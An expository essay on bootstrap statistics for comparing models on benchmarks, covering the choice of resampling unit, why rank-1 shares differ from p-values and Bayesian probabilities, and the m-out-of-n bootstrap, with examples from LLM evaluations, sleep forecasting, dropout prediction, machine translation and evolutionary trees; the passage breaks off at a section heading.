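Language models can give different outputs to the same prompt, so researchers often collect many outputs per prompt, which quickly makes a sample look large. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied how training a model on narrow bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. One part of the evaluation had 50 outputs for each of eight questions, or 400 per model. Nadaf used the prompt as the unit because outputs from the same prompt are correlated, and counting them separately would inflate the sample size. That part of the evaluation therefore has eight units for a claim about how the model behaves on new questions.

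*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* follows the same rule. Eight models each listed the rules, conditions and other parts of a prompt, two to five times per prompt. A prompt's score is the average overlap between the lists, from 0 for no shared items to 1 for identical lists. Because this score combines all the runs on a prompt, each joint draw resamples whole prompts. Of the 10,000 resamples, 9,583 were usable.

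The paper reports how often each model kept its own place in the table, which for the leader is the rank-1 share:

| Place | Average overlap | Resamples in which the model kept its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.96 | 68% |
| 2nd | 0.94 | 68% |
| 3rd to 6th | 0.80 to 0.70 | 27% to 48% |
| 7th | 0.58 | 86% |
| 8th | 0.39 | 99% |

The bottom of the ranking is stable because the last model is far behind the seventh, which is well behind the sixth. The middle four are close together and keep swapping places.

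The top two models are also hard to compare because the leader has results on only three prompts, while the runner-up has results on 22. In the usable resamples, the leader's score is based on an average of two different prompts. Joint draws can't make the comparison fair, because most of the runner-up's score comes from prompts on which the leader has no results. The paper rightly concludes that the evidence doesn't show which of the two is more reproducible.

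### Many measurements of few people

A test set that looks large can contain few units to resample. *Where Does EEG Sleep-Onset Forecasting Skill Arise?* (Amini, Alijanpour and colleagues, 2026) tested models that use a sleeper's brain waves to forecast, every 30 seconds, whether sleep stage N2 will begin within five minutes. The internal test had 809 forecasts from 15 people, each recorded for one night. The external test had 1,438 forecasts from 17 people, 11 of whom contributed two nights.

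Successive forecasts for one person concern the same event and use adjacent stretches of the same recording. Additional forecasts therefore provide a lot of information about that person's night but little about other people. For this reason, Amini and colleagues resampled people in their bootstrap and kept each person's forecasts together. Some of their comparisons within a single sleep stage include 13 or 14 people, because not everyone had forecasts in that stage.

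The resulting intervals are wide. In the internal test, a neural network had a Brier score 19.1% lower than a simpler model trained on the same people, with a 95% interval for the improvement of −0.4% to 36.4%. Because this interval includes zero, the network's lead over hundreds of forecasts is compatible with no lead among new sleepers.

The unit can also change which model leads. People who take longer to fall asleep contribute more forecasts, so they count for more in an average over forecasts. On that average, a simple model beat a constant forecast in the external test, with Brier scores of 0.154 and 0.160. When Amini and colleagues averaged within each person first, giving everyone equal weight, the constant forecast was slightly ahead, at 0.207 against 0.208. Neuhof and Benjamini's MMLU analysis avoids this problem only because they took the same number of questions from every subject.

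Even with the right unit, percentile intervals are rough with so few people. For 15 units, the bootstrap standard error is about 3% too small. The percentile interval also extends only about 1.96 of these standard errors on each side, whereas an exact interval for normal data would use 2.14 to allow for uncertainty in the standard error. The resulting interval is about 12% too narrow, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 92% of the time, even in the favorable case of normal data. With skewed data, one unusual sleeper can strongly affect the whole interval, because each person is absent from about 36% of the resamples and appears at least twice in another 26%.

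*GYROval* cites Cameron and Miller for a minimum of roughly 50 clusters, and says that with 11 to 20 clusters a test at the nominal 5% level gives false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects more broadly to normal-curve intervals when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions, and reports that they also fail in simulations with clustered questions. Amini and colleagues call their intervals approximate for this reason. A rank-1 share from 15 people is also approximate, even with 10,000 resamples.

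### Students and courses in the dropout benchmark

The dropout benchmark has 9,778 test enrollments but possibly fewer students, because a student can enroll more than once. Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal, who published the data in *Open University Learning Analytics dataset* (2017), report 32,593 students, but that is the number of rows in their student table, where each row is an enrollment. The table also has a column for earlier attempts at the same module. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026), which uses the same cohort, counts 28,785 different students, so 3,808 of the enrollments are additional ones by students already counted.

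This hardly matters for the bootstrap. If every returning student had exactly two enrollments, a random 30% test set would contain both enrollments of about 340 students. Even if each student's enrollments were perfectly correlated, the design effect would be 1.07, and the standard error would grow by less than 4%. With three enrollments per returning student, it would grow by about 5%.

The overlap between training and test data is larger. Da Silva and colleagues split the data by enrollment, not by student, so no enrollment appears in both sets, but a student can. On the same assumption of two enrollments each, about 1,600 test enrollments, or 16%, belong to students who also appear in the training data. The models had already been trained on a record with much the same background information for each of those students. Resampling students instead of enrollments wouldn't fix this, because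 the bootstrap redraws only test rows. The fix would be a new split by student, or a rule like the one *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) applies to the same data, which keeps only each student's first registration.

Courses are a more serious source of dependence. The 22 runs of seven modules have about 444 test enrollments each. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* resamples whole runs, because the students in one run share its content, calendar and assessments. With clusters this large, a correlation of just 0.01 between paired differences gives a design effect of 5.4 and multiplies the standard error by 2.3. A two-model share of 90%, like the forest's on concordance, would drop to about 71%. The true correlation could be lower or higher, and anyone with the stored predictions could find out by drawing runs. (Kuzilek and colleagues also mention study groups of about 20 students with a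 shared tutor, but their published tables don't identify the groups, so no one can resample those.)

Each choice of unit answers a different question about the forest:

| Unit | Number in the test set | What would be new in a repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | 9,778 | Enrollments in the same 22 runs |
| Student | about 9,400 | Students in the same 22 runs |
| Run of a module | 22 | Runs |
| Module | 7 | Modules |

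Da Silva and colleagues resampled enrollments (the first row). They checked that all 22 runs appear in both the training and test data, and they limited their findings to enrollments in those shared courses. Because the runs are fixed for that claim, resampling enrollments is close to right.

They also suggest that an institution score all its active enrollments at the end of week four and contact students whose predicted risk exceeds 30%. A university that did this would be scoring students in a future run, such as next October's, so the unit to resample would be the run. The data contain 22 runs, but several repeat the same module. For predictions about new modules, the unit would be the module, and the data contain only seven, too few for a useful bootstrap.

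Resampling the 22 runs would show how much the forest's lead varies from course to course, but the models would still have trained on students from all of those courses. To learn how the models do on a new run, researchers have to leave whole runs out of training. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* does this as a secondary analysis, and also trains on the 2013 runs and tests on the 2014 runs. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) compared random splits with splits that hold out whole groups. Holding out groups lowered the performance score for the Open University data by 0.062, which the audit describes as small, and lowered the score for another dataset from 0.614 to 0.484. The ranking would stay the same if every model lost equally, but the forest leads DeepSurv by only 0.012 on concordance, so a small difference in their losses could reverse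 their order.

Pairs of enrollments are also the wrong unit to resample when the metric is concordance. The 9,778 enrollments form almost 48 million pairs, and each enrollment appears in thousands of them. Resampling pairs would treat them as independent and make any lead look certain. Da Silva and colleagues instead resampled enrollments and then computed the concordance.

### If the benchmark is not a random sample

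An obvious objection to resampling is that if the units are not a random sample of anything, it is unclear what the sampling variance refers to. Nobody drew the 57 subjects of MMLU at random from a list of all subjects. Kuzilek and colleagues chose seven modules from several hundred because these had more than 500 students per run, at least two runs, online activity data and a significant number of failing students. Anonymization then cut the number of students from 38,239 to 32,593, with software set to prefer removing outliers.

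The objection is factually correct. Miller's pool of unseen questions is explicitly hypothetical, and no procedure guarantees that a benchmark resembles it. Someone who makes no claim beyond the benchmark can consistently omit an error bar for the choice of units, but hardly anyone limits their claims this way. A statement that one model knows more than another, or that a university should prefer the forest, is about cases outside the test, so it needs an assumption about how those cases relate to the ones inside. The usual assumption is that the units are a random sample of similar units, and naming the unit at least lets readers criticize that assumption. For example, they can accept or reject "new students in these 22 runs" as the population.

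Even when the units weren't sampled at random, the share shows how much the leader's position depends on the particular mix of units, because each resample gives some units more weight and drops others. Low shares are more trustworthy than high ones. If modest changes in the mix of subjects often put another model first, the lead is fragile however the subjects were chosen. A high share shows only that the leader usually stays first when the units at hand are reweighted. A forest that stayed first under every reweighting of seven large modules with many failing students could still lose on a small module where almost everyone passes.

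## Why the share is neither a p-value nor the probability of being best

With only two models, a rank-1 share of 90% corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10, but only in a one-sided test whose direction someone chose in advance. For a person who started with one particular prior belief about the models, the same share is a 90% chance that the leader is the best model. Readers often interpret the share in one of these ways without the conditions.

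### Two models

Let D be the average paired difference between models A and B, and s its standard error. If the resampled differences are roughly normal,

share of A ≈ Φ(D/s)

Under the null hypothesis, the difference would scatter around zero on fresh test sets, with a standard deviation of about s. The probability of a difference of D or more in A's favor is then

one-sided p ≈ 1 − Φ(D/s)

Brendan O'Connor gives this formula in a blog post, *p-values, CDF’s, NLP etc* (2012). One minus A's share is therefore about the one-sided p-value.

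The one-sided p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the results, but the leader is whichever model scored higher in those results. Suppose the two models are equally good. Across test sets, D/s then follows a standard normal curve, and Φ(D/s) is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. A's share is above 90% on one test set in ten, and below 10% on another one in ten, where B leads with a share above 90%. So the leader has a share above 90% on one test set in five.

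| Leader's share | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 97.5% | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The last column is also the proportion of test sets on which two equal models would produce a leader's share at least that high.

In the dropout benchmark, the forest ranked first on concordance in 90% of resamples and DeepSurv ranked first in all the others, so this is practically a comparison of two models. The published share corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.2. If da Silva and colleagues drew separate resamples for each model, a paired test on the same predictions could give a much smaller p-value.

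These formulas are less accurate when the models differ on few units. In the 100-question example, A and B disagree on 18 questions, and A wins 12 of them. The lecture slides *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)* (O'Connor, 2018) give the exact test for this case, which treats the disagreements as tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 12 or more heads in 18 tosses is 0.119, and the two-sided p-value is 0.238.

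One minus A's share is only about 0.08, lower than the exact p-value, mainly because of how borderline results are counted. The exact p-value includes the whole probability of a 12–6 split, 0.071, whereas the share gives each model half of any tied resample. Counting only half of the 12–6 probability would lower the p-value to 0.084.

### What a test adds

To run a test, a researcher has to state a null hypothesis and work out what results it would produce. Ordinary resamples can't show those results, because they scatter around A's observed lead of six questions.

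One solution is to subtract six from every resampled lead, which centers the leads on zero, and then count how many are still six or more. This is the same as counting the original resamples in which A leads by 12 or more, a little under 10% of the total. The figure is higher than 8% because leads of exactly 12 count in full. Reading-group notes from UFAL (2013), a computational linguistics institute in Prague, explain when the subtraction matters. If the resampled leads are symmetric around the observed lead, as many fall below zero as above twice the observed lead, and the test again gives one minus the share. If they are lopsided, as they can be with few units, the two figures differ.

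The other solution is approximate randomization. The researcher tosses a coin for each question to decide whether to swap A's result with B's, then recomputes the lead. If the models are equally good, the swaps make no systematic difference, so repeating this many times shows how large a lead chance alone produces. Only the 18 questions on which the models disagree can change the lead, so the method reproduces the exact p-values of 0.119 and 0.238, apart from simulation error.

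Finally, the researcher fixes the test's error rate before looking at the results, usually at 5%. This is how often the test would give a false alarm if the null hypothesis were true. With two equal models, declaring the leader better whenever its share reaches 95% would give a false alarm on 10% of test sets, since either model can lead. A 5% error rate requires a threshold of 97.5%. A share published without a threshold has no error rate, even if it is described in words like "largely stable".

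### The dispute in machine translation

The same confusion arose earlier in machine translation. The field's standard score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human translation. The simple formula for the standard error doesn't apply to BLEU because the score isn't an average over sentences. In *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, Koehn (2004) proposed resampling the test sentences and scoring two systems on each resample. If one system won on 95% of the resamples, he concluded that it was "better with 95% statistical significance".

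Koehn checked this rule on systems that translated the same European Parliament sentences into English from different languages. He treated the scores on 30,000 sentences as the truth and split those sentences into small test sets. With 300 sentences per set, the Spanish system beat the Danish one at the 95% level in 65 of 100 sets. The true gap was 2.0 BLEU points. Portuguese and Danish were only 0.5 points apart, and the method gave 13 conclusions at that level, one of them wrong. Over nine pairs of systems and four sizes of test set, he counted how often the winner on the small set was also better on all 30,000 sentences:

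| Share of resamples won | Number of comparisons | Winner truly better |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59.9% | 261 | 52% |
| 60–69.9% | 253 | 72% |
| 70–79.9% | 324 | 77% |
| 80–89.9% | 520 | 88% |
| 90–94.9% | 363 | 95% |
| 95–97.9% | 394 | 98% |

The agreement is impressive, but it doesn't justify reading the share as the probability of being right, because it depends on how much the systems differed. The nine true gaps ranged from 0.5 to 5.1 points, and all but one were at least 1.5. If Koehn had compared systems with almost no difference between them, only about half of the winners would have been truly better, even in the bottom row. He also wrote that at the 95% level one conclusion in 20 should be wrong. But a 5% error rate is the proportion of tests on equal systems that wrongly find a difference. The proportion of conclusions that are wrong depends on how many of the compared systems really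 differ.

Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, complained that researchers were reporting gains as small as 0.3 BLEU points at confidence levels as low as 70%. Two equal systems would give the leader a share of 70% or more on 60% of test sets. Riezler and Maxwell recommended approximate randomization and compared it with a bootstrap centered on the null hypothesis. They built six variants of one translation system that they considered equivalent, and tested the first against each of the others using NIST, a score similar to BLEU. The last column of this table doubles their bootstrap p-values:

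| Variants compared | Randomization p-value | Bootstrap p-value | Bootstrap p-value, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

Riezler and Maxwell concluded that the bootstrap is less accurate than the randomization test and more likely to give false alarms. However, the bootstrap p-values are almost exactly half the randomization test's, and the published procedure suggests a simpler reason. It takes the absolute value of each resampled gap before centering the gaps on zero. When the observed gap is about two standard errors, nearly all the resampled gaps have the same sign, so taking absolute values changes little, and the procedure counts only unusually large gaps in that direction. The randomization test counts both directions.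 Riezler and Maxwell therefore seem to have compared one-sided p-values with two-sided ones, and doubling the bootstrap p-values removes nearly all the difference between the methods.

Their results are also odd for equivalent systems, since even the randomization test gave p-values of 0.05 or less in four of the five comparisons. The variants may not have been quite equivalent, or variant 1 may by chance have done unusually well or badly on the 2,000 sentences that all five comparisons used.

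Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, tested how well p-values predict which system is better. They treated the 24,000 sentences of the Brown corpus as the whole population, drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from it, and compared many pairs of parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The bootstrap p-value was between 0.04 and 0.06 in 942 comparisons, and in 92% of these the parser that led on the test set was also better on the full corpus. They noted that there is no reason in advance to expect a p-value to match the chance of picking the better system.

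The match disappeared when the test sentences came from a different source. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues took 58 pairs of parsers with p-values near 0.05 on one section of a *Wall Street Journal* corpus. The parser that led on that section also led on a second section in 83% of the pairs and on a third in 71%. On the Brown corpus it led in 48%, no better than chance.

Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues plotted the size of each gain against one minus its p-value and noted a curved trend. O'Connor objected in a blog post that the trend was just the normal curve that any p-value comes from. Berg-Kirkpatrick replied in the comments that each pair of systems has its own curve, because the variance of the paired difference depends on the pair. A rank-1 share likewise depends on both the size of the lead and the variance of the paired differences.

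The choice between the paired bootstrap and approximate randomization has mattered little in machine translation. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a guide for translation researchers, cites work by Graham and colleagues in which several tests, including these two, lead to the same conclusions. SacreBLEU, a widely used scoring tool, has offered both since version 2.0.

### More than two models and the problem of regions

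Efron and Tibshirani (1998), in *The Problem of Regions*, worked out when a share of resamples can serve as a confidence level. They consider a researcher who notices a feature in the data, such as a curve with two peaks or a treatment that looks best, and wants to know how confident to be that the feature is real. The feature holds in one region of the space of possible true values and not in the rest. Efron and Tibshirani compare the share of resamples that land in the same region as the data with the confidence level, which they define as one minus the p-value for the null hypothesis that the truth lies outside that region.

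The share and the confidence level agree if the boundary between the regions is flat. The share is higher if the boundary curves away from the observed data and lower if it curves toward the data. In one of their examples, the data are a point in four-dimensional space with normal noise of standard deviation 1 in each direction. The observed point is 7 units from the origin, and the researcher wants to know whether the true point lies outside a ball of radius 5 centered at the origin. Points resampled around the observed point land outside the ball 98.8% of the time, so the share is 98.8%. But if the true point were on the ball's surface, noise would carry the observation out to 7 units or farther 4.0% of the time. The p-value is therefore 4.0% and the confidence level is 96.0%. The p-value is more than three times the 1.2% of resampled points that land inside the ball, because more than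 half of the directions from a point on the ball's surface lead outward, so noise tends to increase the distance from the center.

A second round of resampling can correct for this. The researcher resamples around the boundary point nearest to the data and records the proportion q of these resamples that land in the region of interest. With a flat boundary, q is one half. In general,

confidence level ≈ Φ(Φ⁻¹(share) − 2Φ⁻¹(q))

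where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion back into a number of standard deviations. In the example q is 0.619, and the correction lowers 98.8% to 95.1%, close to the exact figure.

For two models compared on average scores, the boundary is the set of cases where their true scores are equal. This boundary is flat, which is why the simple relation between share and p-value holds. The boundary can curve with metrics such as concordance, but the effect of the curvature fades as the number of units grows, and 9,778 enrollments should be plenty.

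With a third model, the region where A is best has a corner, where the boundary at which A ties with B meets the boundary at which A ties with C. Suppose A leads both rivals by 1.645 standard errors of the gap, and the three scores have independent errors of equal size. A beats each rival in 95% of resamples but comes first in only 91%. To show that A is best, a researcher has to reject both "B is at least as good" and "C is at least as good". Each one-sided p-value is 0.05, so the confidence level is 95%, and A's share of 91% understates it. This applies when the researcher named A in advance, since picking the leader from several tied models makes the share overstate the confidence level.

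The correction formula can fail near corners. Efron and Tibshirani tried it on choosing among five polynomial curves for cholesterol data. They resampled around a point on the boundary between the constant and quadratic curves, but 44% of the resamples favored one of the other three. They solved this by considering one alternative at a time, which for a leaderboard means comparing the leader with each rival separately.

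When there are more than two regions, a confidence level can rise as the claim becomes more specific. In a variant of the ball example, Efron and Tibshirani added a boundary at 9.5 units, which narrowed the claim from "more than 5 units from the center" to "between 5 and 9.5 units", yet the confidence level rose from 96.0% to 97.2%. A probability can't rise when a claim is narrowed, which is one reason they also worked out a Bayesian version.

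### The same argument about evolutionary trees

Biologists have argued about the same kind of percentage since 1985, when Joseph Felsenstein applied the bootstrap to evolutionary trees. Researchers resample the positions in aligned DNA or protein sequences and rebuild the tree each time. For each branch of the original tree, they report the percentage of rebuilt trees that contain it, which they call the branch's bootstrap support.

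In 1993, David Hillis and James Bull tested what bootstrap support measures, using simulations and a virus lineage whose true tree they knew from the laboratory. Support was too imprecise to be a useful measure of the chance that new data would produce the same branch, and it usually underestimated the chance that the branch was real. Under favorable conditions, branches with 70% support were real at least 95% of the time.

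Rank-1 shares are imprecise in the same way. Suppose A's true lead over B is 1.645 standard errors, so A would come first on 95% of fresh test sets. The observed lead differs from the true lead by chance, and resampling adds the same amount of noise again, so A's share averages 88% across test sets, with the middle 80% of its values running from 64% to 99.8%. Susko (2007), in *Using minimum bootstrap support for splits to construct confidence regions for trees*, reports the same downward bias when biologists read bootstrap support as the probability that a true branch will appear in the estimated tree.

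Felsenstein and Hirohisa Kishino replied to Hillis and Bull that the bootstrap was sound but had been misinterpreted. In their view, one minus the support is roughly a p-value for the null hypothesis that the branch doesn't exist, and a p-value isn't the probability that a hypothesis is true. In 1996, Efron, Elizabeth Halloran and Susan Holmes used the geometry of regions to defend Felsenstein's method. They argued that support has no general downward bias, because it can be too high or too low depending on how a region's boundary curves, and they used a second round of resampling to correct for this.

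Susko treats support as a test statistic rather than a p-value, so its normal range has to be found for each dataset. He takes the support of the weakest branch in a tree and resamples the resamples to estimate how low that support can be when the tree is the true one. The cutoff for keeping a tree in the 95% confidence region was 6% for a set of mammal sequences and 31% for a set of HIV sequences. Under the conventional reading, it would have been 5% for both. These figures are rough, with only 100 resamples at each level, but they suggest that the same percentage can be weak evidence in one dataset and strong evidence in another.

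Support can also be high for a branch that is wrong. *Weighted bootstrapping* (Makarenkov, Boc and colleagues, 2010) describes a known case in which two tree-building methods settle on the wrong tree as the sequences get longer, and give its branches very high support. The paper recommends reading support only as the probability of finding the branch again with the same method in data that have the same distribution as the original sample. *Robust and Efficient Confidence Limits for Phylogenomic Inference of Organismal Relationships* (Sharma and Kumar, 2025) warns that the standard bootstrap can be overconfident when researchers join hundreds of genome segments into one alignment, because it ignores differences between the segments. Pooling questions from different subjects has the same effect on a leader's share.

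### The share as a Bayesian probability

In Bayesian statistics, "the probability that A is the best model" has a definite meaning. A researcher states a prior, which says how plausible each possible truth was before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. Rubin showed in 1981 how to get a posterior from something very close to the bootstrap. His Bayesian bootstrap gives each unit a random weight, with all weights adding up to one, instead of drawing units a whole number of times. The fraction of weightings in which A scores best is the posterior probability that A is best, given three premises:

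1. The units are independent draws from one population.
2. The population contains only the kinds of unit that turned up in the test set, so the only unknown is how common each kind is.
3. The prior adds no information about how common they are, in the sense that after the test every possible set of proportions for the observed units is equally plausible.

In the 100-question example, the Bayesian bootstrap gives A a 93% probability of being better than B, while A's rank-1 share is 92%. The two methods give similar results because their random weights have almost the same spread.

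Rubin called the assumptions behind both methods "somewhat peculiar" and warned that the results are generally sensitive to them. The second premise is false for most test sets, though it does little harm to an average over thousands of units. The third matters more in a comparison of models, where it works like a flat prior on the gap between two models. Under that prior, a true gap of thirty points was as plausible before the test as a gap of half a point. Efron and Tibshirani show that with normal data and a flat prior, the posterior probability equals the share exactly.

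Few people who compare similar models believe that. Suppose instead that true gaps follow a normal curve around zero with standard deviation t. The probability that the leader is truly better is then

Φ((D/s) × t/√(t² + s²))

which is always below the share:

| Typical size of true gaps (t) | Share of 64% | Share of 90% | Share of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard error | 56% | 72% | 77% |
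| One standard error | 60% | 82% | 88% |
| Two standard errors | 63% | 87% | 93% |
| Flat prior | 64% | 90% | 95% |

Reading a 90% share as a 90% probability therefore assumes that true gaps between models tend to be much larger than the test's standard error. This is reasonable for a large test of very different models, but not for a crowded leaderboard, where each new entry improves on the last by a fraction of a standard error.

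The table also helps to explain the translation and parsing experiments. In parser comparisons with p-values near 0.05, the leaders had shares of about 95% and 92% of them were truly better, as we would expect if true gaps were typically a little under two standard errors. Koehn's winners were truly better slightly more often than their shares implied, because none of his pairs had a true gap near zero.

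A prior that is flat over one quantity can be uneven over another. In the four-dimensional example, a prior that is flat over the space favors large distances from the center, because there is far more space at a distance of 10 than at a distance of 1. This prior gives a probability of 1.2% that the true point is inside the ball. A prior that treats all distances as equally plausible gives 4.1%, almost the same as the p-value.

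### The share as a diagnostic

Da Silva and colleagues never claimed to be running a test, and a diagnostic doesn't have to be one. According to *The efficiency of different search strategies in estimating parsimony jackknife, bootstrap*, many biologists likewise treat branch support in evolutionary trees as an indication of how well the data back one branch relative to another, without testing any hypothesis.

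This is a fair defense if the conclusions stay modest. On one test set, shares can show which of a model's leads is more sensitive to the choice of units and which rival is closest. For example, da Silva and colleagues need no null hypothesis to describe the Brier ranking as "partially shared" between the forest and Neural-MTLR, or to report that the Brier scores of the models that use week-by-week data are so close that none of these models has a stable lead.

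A low share is also enough reason not to claim that the leader is best. A forest that loses first place in 36% of resamples hasn't been shown to have the best Brier score, and no reasonable test or prior would change that for the published figures. A high share doesn't so easily justify claiming that the leader is best, because two equal models produce a high share fairly often. An author who writes that a leader is "better" or "not there by luck" needs a test with a stated error rate or a posterior with a stated prior.

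Even then, the result would concern only the sign of the difference. O'Connor calls getting the sign right "an awfully minimal requirement" for an important result. The forest's Brier score is 0.0013 better than Neural-MTLR's, about half a standard error if their errors are independent. With a hundred times as many enrollments, the forest would beat Neural-MTLR in practically every resample even if its observed lead were still 0.0013.

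## Near-ties and the inflated score of the winner

A larger test set reliably shows which of two models is better only if the true gap between them is large compared with the standard error. If the gap is no larger than about the standard error, the models are in a near-tie, and the ordinary bootstrap can give almost any rank-1 share. The luck that decides a near-tie also inflates the winner's score.

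### One dose of noise too many

Suppose model A's true lead over model B is g standard errors. On a fresh test set of the same size, A would come first with probability Φ(g). A researcher doesn't know g and has only the observed lead, which is g + z standard errors. Here z is the luck of this particular test set, and it follows a standard normal curve. Resampling scatters the lead around g + z, so

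share of A ≈ Φ(g + z)

The share contains a dose of noise, z, that is absent from the probability it is supposed to estimate.

If A is truly better, g grows with the square root of the number of units and eventually becomes much larger than z, so the share and the true probability both approach 100%. If the models are exactly equal, g is zero and A's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, however large the test set is.

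Peter Hall and Hugh Miller extend this argument to rankings of any fixed number of items in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*. They prove that, as the sample grows, the bootstrap distribution of an item's rank approaches the correct one only if the item has no ties or near-ties. Otherwise the bootstrap distribution still varies from sample to sample, however large the samples are.

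The borderline case in the theorem is a gap proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of units. Real gaps don't shrink as a test gains units, but Hall and Miller let them shrink in the mathematics so that the items stay equally hard to separate at every sample size. This mimics a test that is too small to separate its models reliably. Their proof covers items measured on independent samples, such as schools with different students. The two-model argument also works for joint draws if the standard error is computed for the paired difference.

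They illustrate the extra noise with five items whose true values are equal. On fresh data, each item is equally likely to take any of the five ranks, so its average rank is 3 and the variance is 2. Suppose the observed value of one item is a standard error too high, while the other four are exactly right. In ordinary resamples, that item has an average rank of 1.95 and a variance of 1.4, so it looks better than it is and its rank looks more stable than it is. Under the same assumptions, its rank-1 share works out at about 49%, compared with a 20% chance of coming first on fresh data.

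### What the ordinary bootstrap still gets right

The ordinary bootstrap works well when the sample is large enough to resolve the gaps between items. In one simulation, Hall and Miller ranked ten items whose true means were a tenth of a standard deviation apart. The 90% rank intervals shrank as the sample grew, as they should.

In large samples, the resampled ranks cover the correct set of possible ranks even when items tie. If five of ten items tie for the top, the resampled ranks of those five spread over places 1 to 5 and almost never reach 6 to 10. Only the frequencies within the first five places are wrong. When very many items are close together, the intervals have the right order of magnitude but are off by a constant factor.

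For a leaderboard, ordinary resamples therefore identify the contenders for first place fairly well, but they give a poor estimate of each contender's chance of being first, which is what a rank-1 share is supposed to measure.

### Drawing fewer units

The usual remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws m units from a test set of n, with m smaller than n. It may seem odd to throw information away, but it dilutes the luck in the observed lead:

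1. The observed lead is g + z standard errors, whatever the size of the resamples.
2. A resample of m units is noisier than one of n units, so the resampled lead scatters more widely, by a factor of √(n/m).
3. A's share therefore becomes Φ(√(m/n) × (g + z)).
4. If m is a small fraction of n, the luck term √(m/n) × z is close to zero. For two equal models, g is zero too, and the share is close to the correct 50%.
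5. If the true lead is large enough, √(m/n) × g is still large, and the share stays close to the correct 100%.

The next table applies this formula to a test set of 10,000 units. Each range contains the middle 80% of the shares that model A would get across many test sets.

| A's true lead, in standard errors | A's chance of first place on a fresh test set | Share when drawing 10,000 | Share when drawing 2,500 | Share when drawing 100 |
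|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10–90% | 26–74% | 45–55% |
| 1 | 84% | 39–99% | 44–87% | 49–59% |
| 2 | 98% | 76–100% | 64–95% | 53–63% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97–98% |

Drawing 100 units works very well in the first row and well in the last. It fails badly in the two middle rows, because √(m/n) shrinks the true lead as well as the part due to luck. A model with a 98% chance of winning on fresh data gets a share of about 58%. Hall and Miller's general condition is that every gap must be either much larger than 1/√m or much smaller than 1/√n. Gaps in between are big enough to matter on the full test set but too small to show up in the resamples, and closely matched models may well have gaps of this size.

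Hall and Miller also tried the method on real data, a ranking of 75 secondary schools in New South Wales by the percentage of final-year exams in which students earned a credit. With the ordinary bootstrap, the 95% rank intervals were more than 14 places wide on average. Drawing 35.5% of each school's exams made the intervals 58% wider, and the widest one then covered 81% of the possible ranks.

Drawing 35.5% of the exams multiplies the standard error of every school's score by 1/√0.355, or 1.68, so the rank intervals had to widen by roughly that factor. The widening is therefore not new evidence about the schools. The reasons to prefer the wider intervals are the theorem and simulations with known ties. In one simulation with 1,000 observations, five of ten items tied for the top and the other five for the bottom. Drawing 300 observations gave rank distributions closer to the even spread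 that ties should produce.

### The unsettled choice of m

The choice of m can change the conclusion. In the dropout benchmark, the forest had a 90% share on concordance. By the two-model formula, that share would have been about 79% if da Silva and colleagues had drawn 3,900 of the 9,778 enrollments, and about 55% if they had drawn 100. Both sizes follow rules from the literature, since 3,900 is n to the power 0.9 and 100 is roughly the square root of n.

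The theory requires only that m grow without limit while m/n shrinks to zero, which gives little guidance on choosing m for a test set of a given size. Hall and Miller show that, under certain conditions, the squared error of the rank distribution is about C₁/m + C₂m/n. The first term is large when m is too small for the normal approximation, and the second is large when m is so close to n that the resamples reproduce the chance differences in the original sample. The best m is then proportional to √n, but the constants C₁ and C₂ are hard to estimate, so Hall and Miller propose choosing the m for which the bootstrap's pairwise winning probabilities best match estimates of the true ones. This method gave the 35.5% for the schools. They concede that it contains a logarithmic factor that other researchers could reasonably set differently.

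The same problem arises outside rankings. Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, reviewed failures of the ordinary bootstrap and analyzed the effect of drawing fewer than n units. Bickel and Sakov (2008), in *On the Choice of m in the m out of n Bootstrap*, called the choice of m, the number of units drawn, "a key issue" and studied a rule that picks it from the data. Under the rule, one computes the rescaled bootstrap distribution at a series of decreasing resample sizes and picks the point where it changes least from one size to the next.

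Dalitz and Lögler (2024), in *moonboot*, compared several rules for choosing the subsample size m. Their simulations drew units without replacement and covered four statistics, none of them a ranking. The fixed rule of drawing the cube root of n units did decently for one statistic and poorly for another. A rule based on the stability of the interval endpoints never reached the nominal 95% coverage, and for one statistic its coverage was only about 70% even in large samples. Bickel and Sakov's rule did better, with coverage that approached 95% as the samples grew, but the m it selected varied considerably between samples of the same size.

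Dalitz and Lögler found that, for an ordinary average, drawing fewer units was competitive only with about 2,000 or more observations and a lucky choice of the resample size m. Researchers therefore have no reason to use smaller resamples for a confidence interval for a single model's average score. For ranks, they can at least report the shares for several values of m. Hall and Miller suggest doing this when there are far more items than observations, and treating m as a setting for how sensitive the ranking should be to small gaps.

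### The winner's curse

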